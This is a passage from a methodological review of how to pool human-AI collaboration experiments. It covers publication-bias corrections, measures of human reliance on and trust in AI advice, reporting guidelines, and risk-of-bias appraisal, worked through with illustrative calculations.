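PET-PEESE estimates the result of an infinitely large experiment by extending the line from Egger's regression to a standard error of zero. PET (precision-effect test) uses the intercept of that line, *b*₀, as the estimate. If the intercept differs significantly from zero, the analyst switches to PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error), which repeats the regression with the squared standard error in place of the standard error. The method assumes that bias disappears as experiments grow and that nothing else links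 effect size to sample size.

For augmentation in 2024, the published I² and tau imply a typical standard error of about 0.16. With a slope of 1.96, a rough PET estimate of the corrected average is 0.64 − 1.96 × 0.16, or about 0.3. It ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 over the slope's confidence interval. If half of the slope is an artefact of g, the correction would only reduce the average to about 0.5. The estimate is imprecise because true effects vary so much that even large experiments disagree.

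Selection models estimate how much a result's p-value affects its chance of publication. Suppose journals published 100 significant results with an average effect of 0.8 and 100 non-significant ones with an average effect of 0.2. The plain average is 0.5. If non-significant results were half as likely to be published, researchers must have obtained about twice as many of them as significant ones, and the corrected average is 0.4. The usual model estimates this relative chance by assuming that true effects follow a bell curve and comparing the published results with what the curve predicts. It allows for heterogeneity, but it can give misleading results if the effects don't follow a bell curve, and synergy effects probably don't.

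According to *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects*, most methods of correcting for publication bias don't perform well across different conditions, such as different degrees of heterogeneity. Choosing the best method for a dataset is circular, because reviewers would need to have already corrected for bias to know which conditions apply. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA) avoids this choice by fitting many models, with and without a true effect and with and without publication bias, and averaging them, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The result depends less on any one model, but it can still be wrong if all the models share a false assumption.

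Berger and colleagues used this method to re-analyze the 2024 synergy data. They report separate estimates for experiments with and without feedback, and the average of the two, weighted by number of effect sizes, is −0.09. This is closer to zero than −0.23, but publication bias may not explain the difference, because the method also changes other assumptions.

### Could publication bias explain the negative synergy?

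Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that publication bias probably couldn't explain the negative average effect of −0.23. They expected any bias to favour experiments in which people and AI did well together, so the true average would be even lower.

However, journals can also be drawn to surprising failures. Researchers in the 2022 survey had expected synergy, so a paper showing that people made a good AI worse would have surprised them. A preference for such papers wouldn't have to be extreme to produce the 2024 result. If the true average were zero, and experiments with positive synergy were 59% as likely to be published as those with negative synergy, the published average would be −0.23.

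Egger's regression would probably not detect this. Even very large experiments differ widely in synergy, so publishing failures more readily would lower the average for large and small experiments by nearly the same amount. In this example, the published average would be −0.23 for experiments with a standard error of 0.1 and −0.24 for those with a standard error of 0.4. Vaccaro and colleagues were therefore too confident in concluding from the funnel tests that the synergy result is robust to publication bias.

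A preference for success could also lower average synergy if journals judge success against people working alone. It would favour experiments in which the AI is the better partner, where augmentation is larger but synergy is 1.0 lower. Each percentage point that selection adds to the share of these experiments therefore lowers average synergy by 0.01. But among experiments in which the same partner is better, selecting those where the combination scored well would raise synergy, so the net effect is hard to predict.

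I² and tau can't show whether publication bias explains the negative average either, and there is no direct evidence that journals in this field prefer to publish failures. For bias alone to explain the average, journals would have to prefer failures fairly strongly in both the older research and the newer work on generative AI. A real loss seems more likely, but the direction of the bias is an assumption that the data don't establish.

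### What the eligibility rules leave out

Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers in their 2024 meta-analysis to control quality, and they kept this rule for AutoAnalysis. The rule excludes preprints, working papers and theses, which may be more likely to include unsuccessful experiments. AutoAnalysis records every candidate paper and the reason for any rejection, so the team could pool the preprints that meet all the other criteria and check whether their average effect is lower than that of the peer-reviewed papers.

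Because the AI-alone arm is optional, it can also be reported selectively. Some teams may have tested the AI alone and left out the result because it made their collaborative system look unnecessary. In that case, the AutoAnalysis synergy estimate of −0.35 is too high (not negative enough). But researchers who want to criticise human-AI collaboration have a reason to include the arm, and their choice would make the estimate too low.

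Most of the experiments lack this arm, so the conclusion could change if their synergy differed modestly from that of the rest. If their synergy averaged 0.05, the average over all 451 would be zero. Researchers could check by running the same AI on the same tasks for a random sample of the experiments that lack the arm, where the materials and the model are still available.

### ChatGPT and learning

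Publication bias has had a larger effect on estimates of how much AI helps students learn. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan pooled 51 studies in 2025 and reported that ChatGPT improved learning performance (effect size 0.867), students' perception of their learning (0.456) and higher-order thinking (0.457). *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reports that these effects "greatly diminish" after correction, leaving no evidence of a benefit.

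Wang and Fan's data were also unreliable. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* describes numerous extraction errors, which a correction for publication bias can't fix. Springer Nature retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026 because of discrepancies in the meta-analysis, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026).

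*Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, collected 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After correction with model averaging, the average effect was 0.196 (0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the uncorrected estimate. The prediction interval ran from −1.52 to 1.91, so the corrected average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular classroom. Results from before and after 2023 did not differ substantially.

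*Color Me Confounded* describes another prominent review, by Deng and colleagues (2025), which covered 62 experiments and also found that ChatGPT generally improved academic performance. There seems to be no separate bias-corrected estimate for this review, and weak control groups in the underlying studies would make one hard to interpret.

Meta-analyses in education have often neglected publication bias. Ropovik, Adamkovic and Greger (2021), in *Neglect of publication bias compromises meta-analyses of educational research*, surveyed five years of meta-analyses in two leading review journals and found that they usually did not adjust for it. According to Code Acts in Education's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Patrick O'Neill more recently audited a sample of meta-analyses on AI in education and concluded that none had assessed publication bias sufficiently.

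Evidence of publication bias varies across this literature. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics education, found weak evidence against publication bias (a Bayes factor of 0.36 for its presence). Its bias-corrected estimate was 0.50, with a credible interval from 0.00 to 0.72. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, Egger's test for learning was not significant (p = 0.585) and trim-and-fill added no studies. The learning effect was already small, ranging from 0.06 to 0.21 in leave-one-out analyses.

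These results matter for AutoAnalysis because Vaccaro and colleagues started their search from three reviews on ChatGPT and learning, including the one by Deng and colleagues. If the augmentation estimate of 0.53 shrank by the same proportion as the estimate from the 67 meta-analyses, it would be about 0.18. There is no evidence that the bias is equally severe, since many of the experiments in AutoAnalysis measure how people perform with the AI available, not what they learned from it.

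Comparing pre-registered experiments with others would be a better check on how much selective reporting raises the average, because researchers who pre-register commit to their outcomes and analysis before they see the results. Vaccaro and colleagues list pre-registration among the features they coded for their 2024 synthesis, but they report no results for it in the paper or its supplement.

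## Pooling measures of reliance and trust

Many experiments record how far people follow the AI's advice, or how much they say they trust it, as well as how well they perform. Reviewers can average these measures just as they average test scores, but the result is harder to interpret. A higher score is always better, while following the AI more often helps only if the extra advice people accept is right. (The calculations in this part are illustrations, except where a source is named.)

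### What the measures count

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), researchers borrowed their usual method from studies of human advice. A person answers a question, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used similar steps.

Suppose someone judges 100 yes-or-no cases this way. Their first answers are right in 64 cases and the AI's in 76. They agree with the AI from the start in 60 cases, and both are right in 50 of those. In the 40 cases where they disagree, the AI is right in 26 and the person in 14. The person switches to the AI's answer in half of these disagreements, whether or not the AI is right, and finishes with 70 correct answers.

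| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Switching | Initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Over-reliance | Wrong AI answers that the person accepts | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| Under-reliance | Correct AI answers that the person rejects | 13 of 76 (17%) |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches when only the AI was right | 13 of 26 (50%) |
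| Relative self-reliance | Refusals to switch when only the person was right | 7 of 14 (50%) |

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed the last two measures in 2023 because a high agreement rate may only mean that the person and the AI already had the same opinion. These measures correspond to the switching rates in the earlier model of relative accuracy.

For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the AI's estimate:

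$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{|\text{final}-\text{initial}|}{|\text{advice}-\text{initial}|}$$

Someone who values a house at $300,000, sees an AI estimate of $400,000 and settles on $325,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.25.

Reviewers can't assume that two papers mean the same thing by "over-reliance". The main text of *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes it as agreeing with incorrect advice, which gives 71% in the example. The formula in its appendix counts only correct first answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides by all initial disagreements. That gives 7 of 40, or 18%, for the same behaviour. The appendix also inverts the fraction for weight of advice, so the house buyer would score 4. Recalculating each measure from the original counts is safer than pooling the published percentages.

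Self-reported trust is a different kind of measure because it records an attitude. People may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or use one they distrust because their job requires it. Neither case shows whether they accept the right advice.

### The same agreement rate with a good AI and a poor one

Agreement of 80% can be too low or too high, depending on how accurate the AI is. The next table compares an AI that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 65% of the time, both on yes-or-no questions.

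| With 80% agreement | AI right 95% of the time | AI right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected, at minimum | 15 of 95 | 0 of 65 |
| Wrong advice accepted, at minimum | 0 of 5 | 15 of 35 |
| Best possible score | 85% | 85% |
| Best possible score compared with the AI alone | 10 points lower | 20 points higher |
| Score if people accept right and wrong advice equally often | 77% | 59% |

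People who agree with the AI 80% of the time in both experiments must be rejecting some good advice from the better AI and accepting some bad advice from the poorer one. The average agreement rate would still be 80%, and would not show either problem.

The rate also includes agreement that the AI did not cause. Someone who is right 70% of the time and ignores the advice would match the better AI in 68% of cases and the poorer one in 56%, if the person's errors are independent of the AI's. Switching avoids this problem but still depends on accuracy. When this person disagrees with the AI, the better AI is right 89% of the time and the poorer one 44%, so the same switching rate could be sensible in one experiment and harmful in the other.

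Researchers sometimes set the AI's accuracy themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose difficult questions on which an AI model was right 75% of the time, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. In some earlier experiments on overseeing AI, the adviser argued for the correct answer only half of the time, which lets researchers study right and wrong advice with equal precision. A participant who always deferred would score 75% in the first design and 50% in the second.

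A measure labelled "appropriate reliance" can rise just because people follow the AI more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured it as the share of trials in which people accepted correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% with the AI's overall advice alone to 66.9% with more detailed advice and explanations. The conditions differed in how often people followed the AI, not in how well they told good advice from bad.

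Across all conditions, people distinguished little between correct and incorrect advice. They overrode 30.5% of the advice, and most of what they overrode was correct (20.8 percentage points, against 9.7 for incorrect advice). They therefore accepted 72% of the correct advice and 61% of the incorrect advice. This 11-point gap is a better measure of their judgement than the overall acceptance rate of 69.5%.

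Reporting only one type of error can make an intervention look better than it is. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), participants saw second opinions from other people or another AI model. When these opinions agreed with the main AI less often, over-reliance fell (p = 0.002) but under-reliance rose (p = 0.038), with no significant effect on appropriate reliance. Pooling only over-reliance results would make this look like a success. The risk is real because 13 of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance.

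### Following too much or following in the wrong cases

People can lose accuracy because they follow the AI too often or too rarely, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these losses. It defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, and compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and uses it perfectly.

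Their method needs four scores:

- The baseline, *R*₀, is the same as for synergy: the score of the better of the person and the AI alone.
- The benchmark, *R*, is the ideal decision-maker's score when choosing between the two answers case by case.
- The restricted benchmark, *R*ᵐ, is the ideal decision-maker's score if they must follow the AI as often as the real person does.
- *B* is the real person's score.

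The two losses are then

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R^m}{R-R_0},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R^m-B}{R-R_0}$$

In the example with 100 cases, suppose that the cases are images and that 30 of the 40 disagreements are about sharp ones, where the AI is right in 24. The other 10 are about blurred images, where it is right in only 2. An ideal decision-maker who can see whether an image is sharp would follow the AI on the sharp ones and the person on the blurred ones:

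| Score | Calculation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: always follow the AI | 50 + 24 + 2 | 76 |
| Benchmark: follow the AI in the 30 sharp cases | 50 + 24 + 8 | 82 |
| Restricted benchmark: follow the AI in only 20 sharp cases | 50 + 16 + 2 + 8 | 76 |
| Real person: switch half of the time in both groups | 50 + 15 + 5 | 70 |

The person gets 12 fewer answers right than the benchmark. Six are lost by following the AI in 50% of disagreements instead of 75%, and six by switching as often on blurred images as on sharp ones. Dividing each six by the possible gain of 6 gives a reliance loss of 1 and a discrimination loss of 1.

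The example also shows why Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of over-reliance. The person should have followed the AI more often, but looks over-reliant because 17 of their 30 errors came from accepting wrong advice and 13 from rejecting correct advice. Ten of the 17 were shared errors, which the person could not have avoided by choosing the other answer.

However, removing the reliance loss would not necessarily gain the person six correct answers. If they switched in 75% of disagreements but still couldn't tell good advice from bad, they would get 73 right, a gain of only three. The restricted benchmark assumes they can tell the two apart perfectly, so the reliance loss measures what they could gain from better-judged reliance rather than from a general increase in trust.

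Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. They relied on the AI more than was ideal, as Bansal's team had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would probably have helped little.

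In Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark was barely above the baseline, so hardly any synergy was possible, however well people used the advice. In the third experiment, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the advice immediately.

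A meta-analysis could pool these losses, but it would need each person's own answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and the correct answer for every case, rather than published averages. Guo and colleagues obtained the data for their reanalyses from the original researchers. They also had to approximate the benchmark, because nobody knows exactly how much a perfect reader could learn from a text or a defendant's profile. Their main method treats the observed data as the full truth, which sets the benchmark too high, but a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

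These ratios, like the share of the achievable gain, become unstable when little gain is possible, as in the hotel experiment. Reviewers could pool the losses in percentage points instead. The framework doesn't yet cover numerical estimates, where people often choose a value between their own and the AI's.

### Syntheses of trust and preference

The main meta-analyses in this area pool measures of what people think of AI or whether they prefer it, and none includes measures of how well people perform with it.

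| Synthesis | What it pools | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Predictors of trust in AI | 65 articles | Features of the person, the AI and the context all predict trust |
| Qin and colleagues, 2025 | Preference for AI over people, in attitudes and behaviour | 442 effect sizes, 82,078 participants | 0.27 in favourable contexts, −0.50 in the rest |
| Zehnle and colleagues, 2025 | Consumers' responses to AI | 440 effect sizes, 76,142 participants | −0.21 on average |
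| *From Tools to Agents* | Acceptance of AI | 287 effect sizes, over 119,000 people | The AI's capability is among the key characteristics |

Kaplan and colleagues found in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that an AI's reliability and its human-like features both predicted trust, and that some predictors of trust were unrelated to the AI's performance. A designer could therefore raise trust without making the AI more accurate, so meta-analysts can't treat higher trust as a benefit in itself.

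Some studies find that people prefer AI (appreciation), and others that they prefer humans (aversion). To explain the difference, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposed that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and don't think the task needs personal treatment. For example, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales, according to MIT Sloan. The average effect in such contexts was d = 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37), where d is the standardized difference without Hedges' correction for small samples. In all other contexts it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37).

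Effects also vary widely around these averages. In the supplement by Qin and colleagues, the 80% prediction interval for the favourable contexts runs from −0.14 to 0.67 with eight outliers removed. If true effects follow a bell curve, people would prefer humans in about one in five of these contexts.

*Not All AI Is Created Equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found an average of −0.21 and argues that resistance to AI depends strongly on context and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Weighting the four groups of contexts in the supplement by Qin and colleagues by their number of effect sizes gives nearly the same average, about −0.2. The agreement is limited support, because the two teams covered much of the same period and may have pooled many of the same studies. As with synergy, the average also depends on what researchers chose to study. Only about a quarter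 of the effect sizes in the supplement come from the favourable group.

*From Tools to Agents* treats AI both as a tool and as an agent that can act partly on its own. Acceptance is still different from performance, because people can accept a tool that makes their decisions worse.

Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. Pooling questionnaire results may therefore overstate how readily people would use AI in the contexts where they like it most.

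### Equal accuracy in comparisons of AI and human advice

Preferring the more accurate adviser is reasonable, even though "aversion" and "appreciation" sound like biases. Qin and colleagues tested 13 moderators, including each country's unemployment rate and internet use, but not the measured accuracy of the AI or of the humans it was compared with. Their capability ratings can't substitute for measured accuracy, because coders rated how capable people perceive AI to be in each context.

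A simple case shows why accuracy matters. If a person's estimate and the advice are both unbiased and have independent errors, with standard deviations σ₁ for the person and σ₂ for the adviser, the ideal weight of advice is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose the person's errors and a human adviser's errors both have a standard deviation of 10, and the AI's have a standard deviation of 5. The ideal weight is 0.5 for the human adviser's advice and 0.8 for the AI's. Someone who gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.6 would count as appreciating AI, although they give the human's advice the ideal weight and the AI's too little.

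Researchers can hold accuracy equal by giving all participants the same advice and changing only whether they label it as coming from a person or an AI. Any difference between the groups must then come from the label. But that difference may not be a bias, because participants can have good reasons to expect one source to be more accurate. To show that participants are mistaken, researchers would also have to tell them how accurate the adviser is or let them find out through feedback.

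### What a synthesis of reliance can conclude

The conclusions depend on how much detail each experiment provides:

| Available data | What a synthesis may conclude |
|---|---|
| Trust ratings | Whether people say they trust the AI more in one condition than in another |
| Agreement or switching rates | Whether people follow the AI more in one condition than in another |
| The same rates, split by whether the AI was right | Whether people accept correct advice more often than incorrect advice |
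| First answer, advice, final answer and correct answer for every trial | How much people lose by relying too much or too little, and how much by relying on the AI in the wrong cases |
| The same, with the order of the trials | Whether people get better at using the advice with experience |

Reviewers can already draw the third conclusion from papers that report over-reliance, under-reliance and the AI's accuracy, provided that the papers use the same definitions. They could pool the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect advice, or an odds ratio. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people's odds of accepting correct advice were about 1.6 times their odds of accepting incorrect advice.

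The last two rows require data that researchers rarely share. Berger and colleagues call for participant- and trial-level data and note that few public datasets exist. Of the ten papers they found with outcome feedback, only three examined how people's use of the AI changed over the trials. The others reported average performance, which could look the same whether people improved steadily or learned nothing.

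Reviewers also need to know which items the AI got wrong, not just how many. Two AI systems with 75% accuracy can pose different problems if one makes obvious mistakes and the other makes errors that most people would make too. An item identifier in each dataset would let reviewers separate the effects of hard items from those of poor judgement.

Even complete trial data would not be enough for much of generative AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that generative AI's outputs often have no fixed correct answer. A person who keeps two paragraphs of a chatbot's draft and rewrites the third has neither accepted nor rejected the advice, so researchers would first have to judge the quality of each part and record what the person did with it.

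## Reporting guidelines and risk-of-bias appraisal

When a paper leaves out the data that reviewers need, the experiment behind it may still be sound. Reviewers have to make three separate judgements that are easy to confuse:

- **Reporting:** does the paper describe the experiment fully enough for others to check and reuse it?
- **Risk of bias:** how likely is it that flaws in the design, conduct or reporting distort the result?
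- **Certainty:** how much confidence does the whole body of evidence justify?

A paper that states that participants chose their own condition is well reported but has a high risk of bias. A careful experiment may have a low risk of bias even though its report omits a standard deviation. Even if every experiment is sound, certainty in the evidence can be low because the results conflict or the participants differ from the people a reader cares about.

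Both large syntheses require papers to supply the necessary statistics. This rule selects studies by how completely they report their results, so it can admit a badly run experiment and exclude a well-run one.

### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Medical researchers have checklists for describing studies of AI:

| Guideline | Type of study | What researchers should report about the AI |
|---|---|---|
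| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | Its version, how they selected its inputs, how people worked with it, how its output affected decisions, and its errors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early tests of decision support in real clinics | How users learned to work with it, how often they followed it, changes made during the study, and safety problems |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | Where the data came from, how the researchers divided them into training and test sets, and how they established the correct diagnosis |

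CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the 2010 edition of CONSORT, the general checklist for randomised trials. A 30-item edition replaced the 2010 edition in 2025.

Some of these items, such as the AI's version and how its output affected decisions, would be just as useful outside medicine. But the guidelines are designed for studies of patients in clinical settings, and they have no dedicated items for crowdworkers' bonuses, attention checks or feedback after each answer. CONSORT-AI also predates ChatGPT and doesn't cover the wording of prompts, which can change how well a chatbot does.

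### A worked appraisal with RoB 2

RoB 2 is Cochrane's tool for judging the risk of bias in a result from a randomised trial. Reviewers answer questions in five domains and rate each domain as low risk, some concerns or high risk. The tool dates from 2019 and is still in use. For example, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) tested whether language models could apply it to 29 trials.

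*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) describes an invented experiment that resembles many real ones. In it, 500 people each make 20 decisions about whether to book a flight. They see the flight's details, an AI's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and the AI's confidence. One randomly assigned group also sees an explanation of the prediction. Everyone starts with $10 and loses $0.50 for booking a delayed flight or rejecting a punctual one. They know that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed, and they get no feedback. The group with explanations follows wrong predictions more often, and the hypothetical researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

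An appraisal with RoB 2 might look like this. (The ratings and calculations in this part are illustrations, except where a source is named.)

| Domain | Finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Assignment was random, but the description doesn't rule out that someone could foresee or influence it | Some concerns |
| Departures from the intended treatment | Nothing suggests that people saw the wrong display | Low |
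| Missing data | There are data from 500 people, but no count of how many started; the extra reading may have made more people quit in the explanation group | Some concerns |
| Measurement of the outcome | Flight records show which flights were delayed, so the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion | Low |
| Selection of the reported result | There is no registered plan, and the researchers could also have analysed accuracy or the rejection of good advice | Some concerns |

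The overall rating would be "some concerns", or "high" if the reviewer thinks the three problems together seriously weaken the result. The researchers could resolve all three with a registered plan, a record of the assignment and a count of dropouts.

Even then, the result wouldn't show that explanations made people's decisions worse. Suppose the AI is right on 16 of the 20 flights. Without explanations, people follow 12 of the 16 correct predictions and 2 of the 4 wrong ones, which gives 14 correct decisions and $7. With explanations, they follow 15 of the correct predictions and 3 of the wrong ones, which gives 16 correct decisions and $8. They follow wrong advice on 15% of flights instead of 10%, but make better decisions and earn more. RoB 2 helps reviewers judge whether the measured difference is distorted, but it doesn't assess whether the researchers chose the right outcome to measure.

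### Checks that general tools miss

Reviewers of human-AI experiments can add checks of their own:

| Check | In the flight experiment | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and prompt | The AI is a predictor trained on past flights, with no prompt | A chatbot's name alone doesn't identify the system, because its version, settings and instructions also affect the output |
| AI-alone accuracy on the same items | 80% on the sample that supplied the flights | If each person gets 20 flights at random, the AI may be right on anything from 13 to 19 of them |
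| Choice of items | From the model's test data, but the method of selection is unclear | Choosing hard or easy flights changes which partner is better |
| Incentives | $0.50 per error | Someone who always copies the AI earns about $8, so careful work adds little |
| Feedback | None | People can't learn how accurate they are or when the AI fails |
| Standard deviations | Not given | Reviewers can't calculate Hedges' g from a statement that a difference was significant |
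| Trial-level data | Not given | Reviewers can't check whether people accepted good advice more often than bad |

The experiment also has no person-alone arm, so it would qualify for neither of the large syntheses, however well the researchers ran it.

One trial shows why the prompt matters even when the AI-alone arm uses the same items. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with an LLM and the usual resources, and 74% for those with the usual resources only. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without LLM access.

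If the researchers wrote a careful prompt for the AI-alone arm while the physicians typed their own questions, the physicians may never have seen advice as good as the AI produced in that arm. To tell whether this happened or the physicians ignored good advice, a reviewer needs the prompts and the answers that each physician received.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* used a standardised prompt, and staff made sure that all the case information was entered. The researchers acknowledge that this setup may overestimate how well the tool would work in practice, where people's prompts vary. They also used only three cases, which early participants may have described to later ones.

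### When a wrong answer isn't evidence of bias

Hullman and colleagues' more basic objection is that participants in the flight experiment didn't have enough information to work out the best decision. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home when the forecast gives a 5% chance of rain has made a reasonable choice, even if it rains. Researchers should therefore compare people's decisions with the best decision that the available information allows, not with what happened. If the information isn't enough to determine a best decision, they can't call a participant's choice biased.

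In the flight experiment, people don't know how often flights are delayed. Leave the confidence score aside, and suppose that the AI correctly identifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a predicted delay is right 80% of the time. If only one in ten is delayed, the chance is

$$P(\text{delay}\mid\text{predicted delay})=\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}\approx 31\%$$

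The best decision is to reject the flight in the first case and book it in the second, although the AI is 80% accurate in both. The confidence score would solve the problem if it gave the chance that a given prediction is right. But Hullman and colleagues define it as the AI's accuracy for flights with these features, regardless of what the AI predicted. Participants are told only that it is the model's "confidence in its prediction".

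The best decision also depends on the payoffs. In another version of the experiment, people gain $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and lose $1 for booking a delayed one. They gain $0.80 for rejecting a delayed flight and lose $0.50 for rejecting a punctual one. They should then book only if the chance of a delay is below about 36%, instead of 50% under the simpler rule. A flight with a 40% chance of delay is worth booking only under the simpler rule, so participants need to know which rule applies.

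If participants have this information, researchers can look for the source of their errors. Participants might start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, combine the evidence badly, or choose badly given what they believe. Without the information, what looks like one of these errors could be a reasonable guess about an unclear task.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies from Vivian Lai and colleagues' survey of decision experiments. The Hullman framework applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

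| Did participants have enough information to identify the best decision? | Studies |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| No | 25 |
| The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell | 4 |

Only 7 of the 39 studies clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers. At least 14 paid a flat fee, which gives participants no indication of how to weigh one kind of error against another.

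Hullman and colleagues write that "at best" over 70% of the studies didn't give people the chance to do well. That figure counts the four unclear studies as failures, while 25 of the 39 studies (64%) clearly failed. The two coders divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, instead of each coding all of them. The studies date from 2018 to 2021, so the share may be different for generative AI. Even so, the problem is common enough to affect how reviewers read this literature.

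The objection doesn't invalidate the pooled averages. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that AI raised people's accuracy, even if the task was poorly specified. But the objection weakens the case for explaining people's shortfall relative to the AI by their irrational reliance on it. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) mention over-reliance and under-reliance as common problems, and Berger and colleagues cite Hullman's argument as a reason to doubt such pessimism.

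However, people need less information to match the AI than to make the best possible decision in every case. In the flight experiment, anyone who always followed the AI would be about 80% accurate. To see that this was a good strategy, they would only need to know that they were less accurate than the AI, which is hard to find out without feedback.

Hullman and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory have their own goals and beliefs, which don't automatically carry over to an experiment. A traveller who will miss a wedding, for example, cares about a delay in a way that a crowdworker doesn't. This is their answer to the objection that a vague task is more realistic because real decisions don't come with known probabilities and payoffs. If researchers leave the goal open, participants will guess at it differently, and the results will mix those guesses with real differences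 in skill.

The reply is stronger for experts working on familiar cases. A radiologist already knows roughly how common tumours are and how harmful it is to miss one. But knowing how common tumours usually are becomes misleading if researchers include tumours in half of the test cases and don't tell the radiologist. This is another reason to report how researchers chose the cases.

### Unclear treatments and control groups in education

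In research on ChatGPT in education, it's often unclear what the experiments compared. In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025) set three minimum conditions for interpreting an effect on learning. Researchers must describe exactly what the treatment was and what the control group did, and their outcome must be a valid measure of learning. Weidlich and colleagues checked some of the experiments in the meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, and only a small minority met all three.

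"Using ChatGPT" can mean having it correct an essay's grammar or talking with it at length as a tutor. *Color Me Confounded* cites a study by Lehman and colleagues in which students learned less when they asked the system for solutions than when they asked for explanations. A teacher can't tell from an average over such different uses which one to adopt.

The control group is just as important. If students with ChatGPT also get more practice, more time or a different teaching method, any of these could explain their higher scores. *Color Me Confounded* checked for these differences and found that experiments reporting a benefit from ChatGPT often had a confound, missing information or both. Research on earlier classroom technologies had similar problems. In a review of virtual reality in science teaching, only 26% of comparisons adequately controlled the teaching method and content.

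Whether an outcome is valid depends on the research question. If students still have ChatGPT during the final test, their scores resemble those from an open-book exam and are a poor measure of what they learned. An augmentation experiment measures how well people perform with AI, so they should have it during the test. A reviewer who pools learning and augmentation experiments should therefore check whether participants had the AI during the test.

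These flaws push the average in different directions. Weidlich and colleagues conclude that the published averages may overstate or understate ChatGPT's benefits. Correcting for publication bias can't fix this, because it doesn't change what the control groups did.

### Peer review as a quality filter

Both large syntheses accepted only peer-reviewed papers. This rule is easy to apply, even for an AI agent, and journal reviewers do catch some mistakes. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe no separate rating of each study's risk of bias in their 2024 paper, and they acknowledge that rigour may still vary. They note that studies used different attention checks and incentives, which could affect the quality of participants' answers.

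Peer review doesn't reliably catch the problems described above. The studies that Hullman and colleagues checked had all appeared at academic conferences or in their associated journals. Deng and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers, but few of those that Weidlich and colleagues checked met the three conditions. Wang and Fan's retracted meta-analysis of ChatGPT and learning had also appeared in a journal.

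A better approach is to rate every study and check whether the average effect changes after excluding the weaker ones, as it did in Haag's review of AI explanations.

Some reviewers skip risk-of-bias appraisal. *Large language model use in clinical oncology* pooled the accuracy of LLMs on medical questions but didn't assess risk of bias or the quality of the evidence "due to high heterogeneity". But widely varying results are a good reason to assess both, since differences in study quality may be one of the causes.

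Risk-of-bias ratings are uncertain. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, describe the assessment process as slow and inconsistent even among experts. Two people should therefore rate each study, and reviewers should publish the reasons for each rating so that readers can disagree with one judgement without rejecting the whole review.

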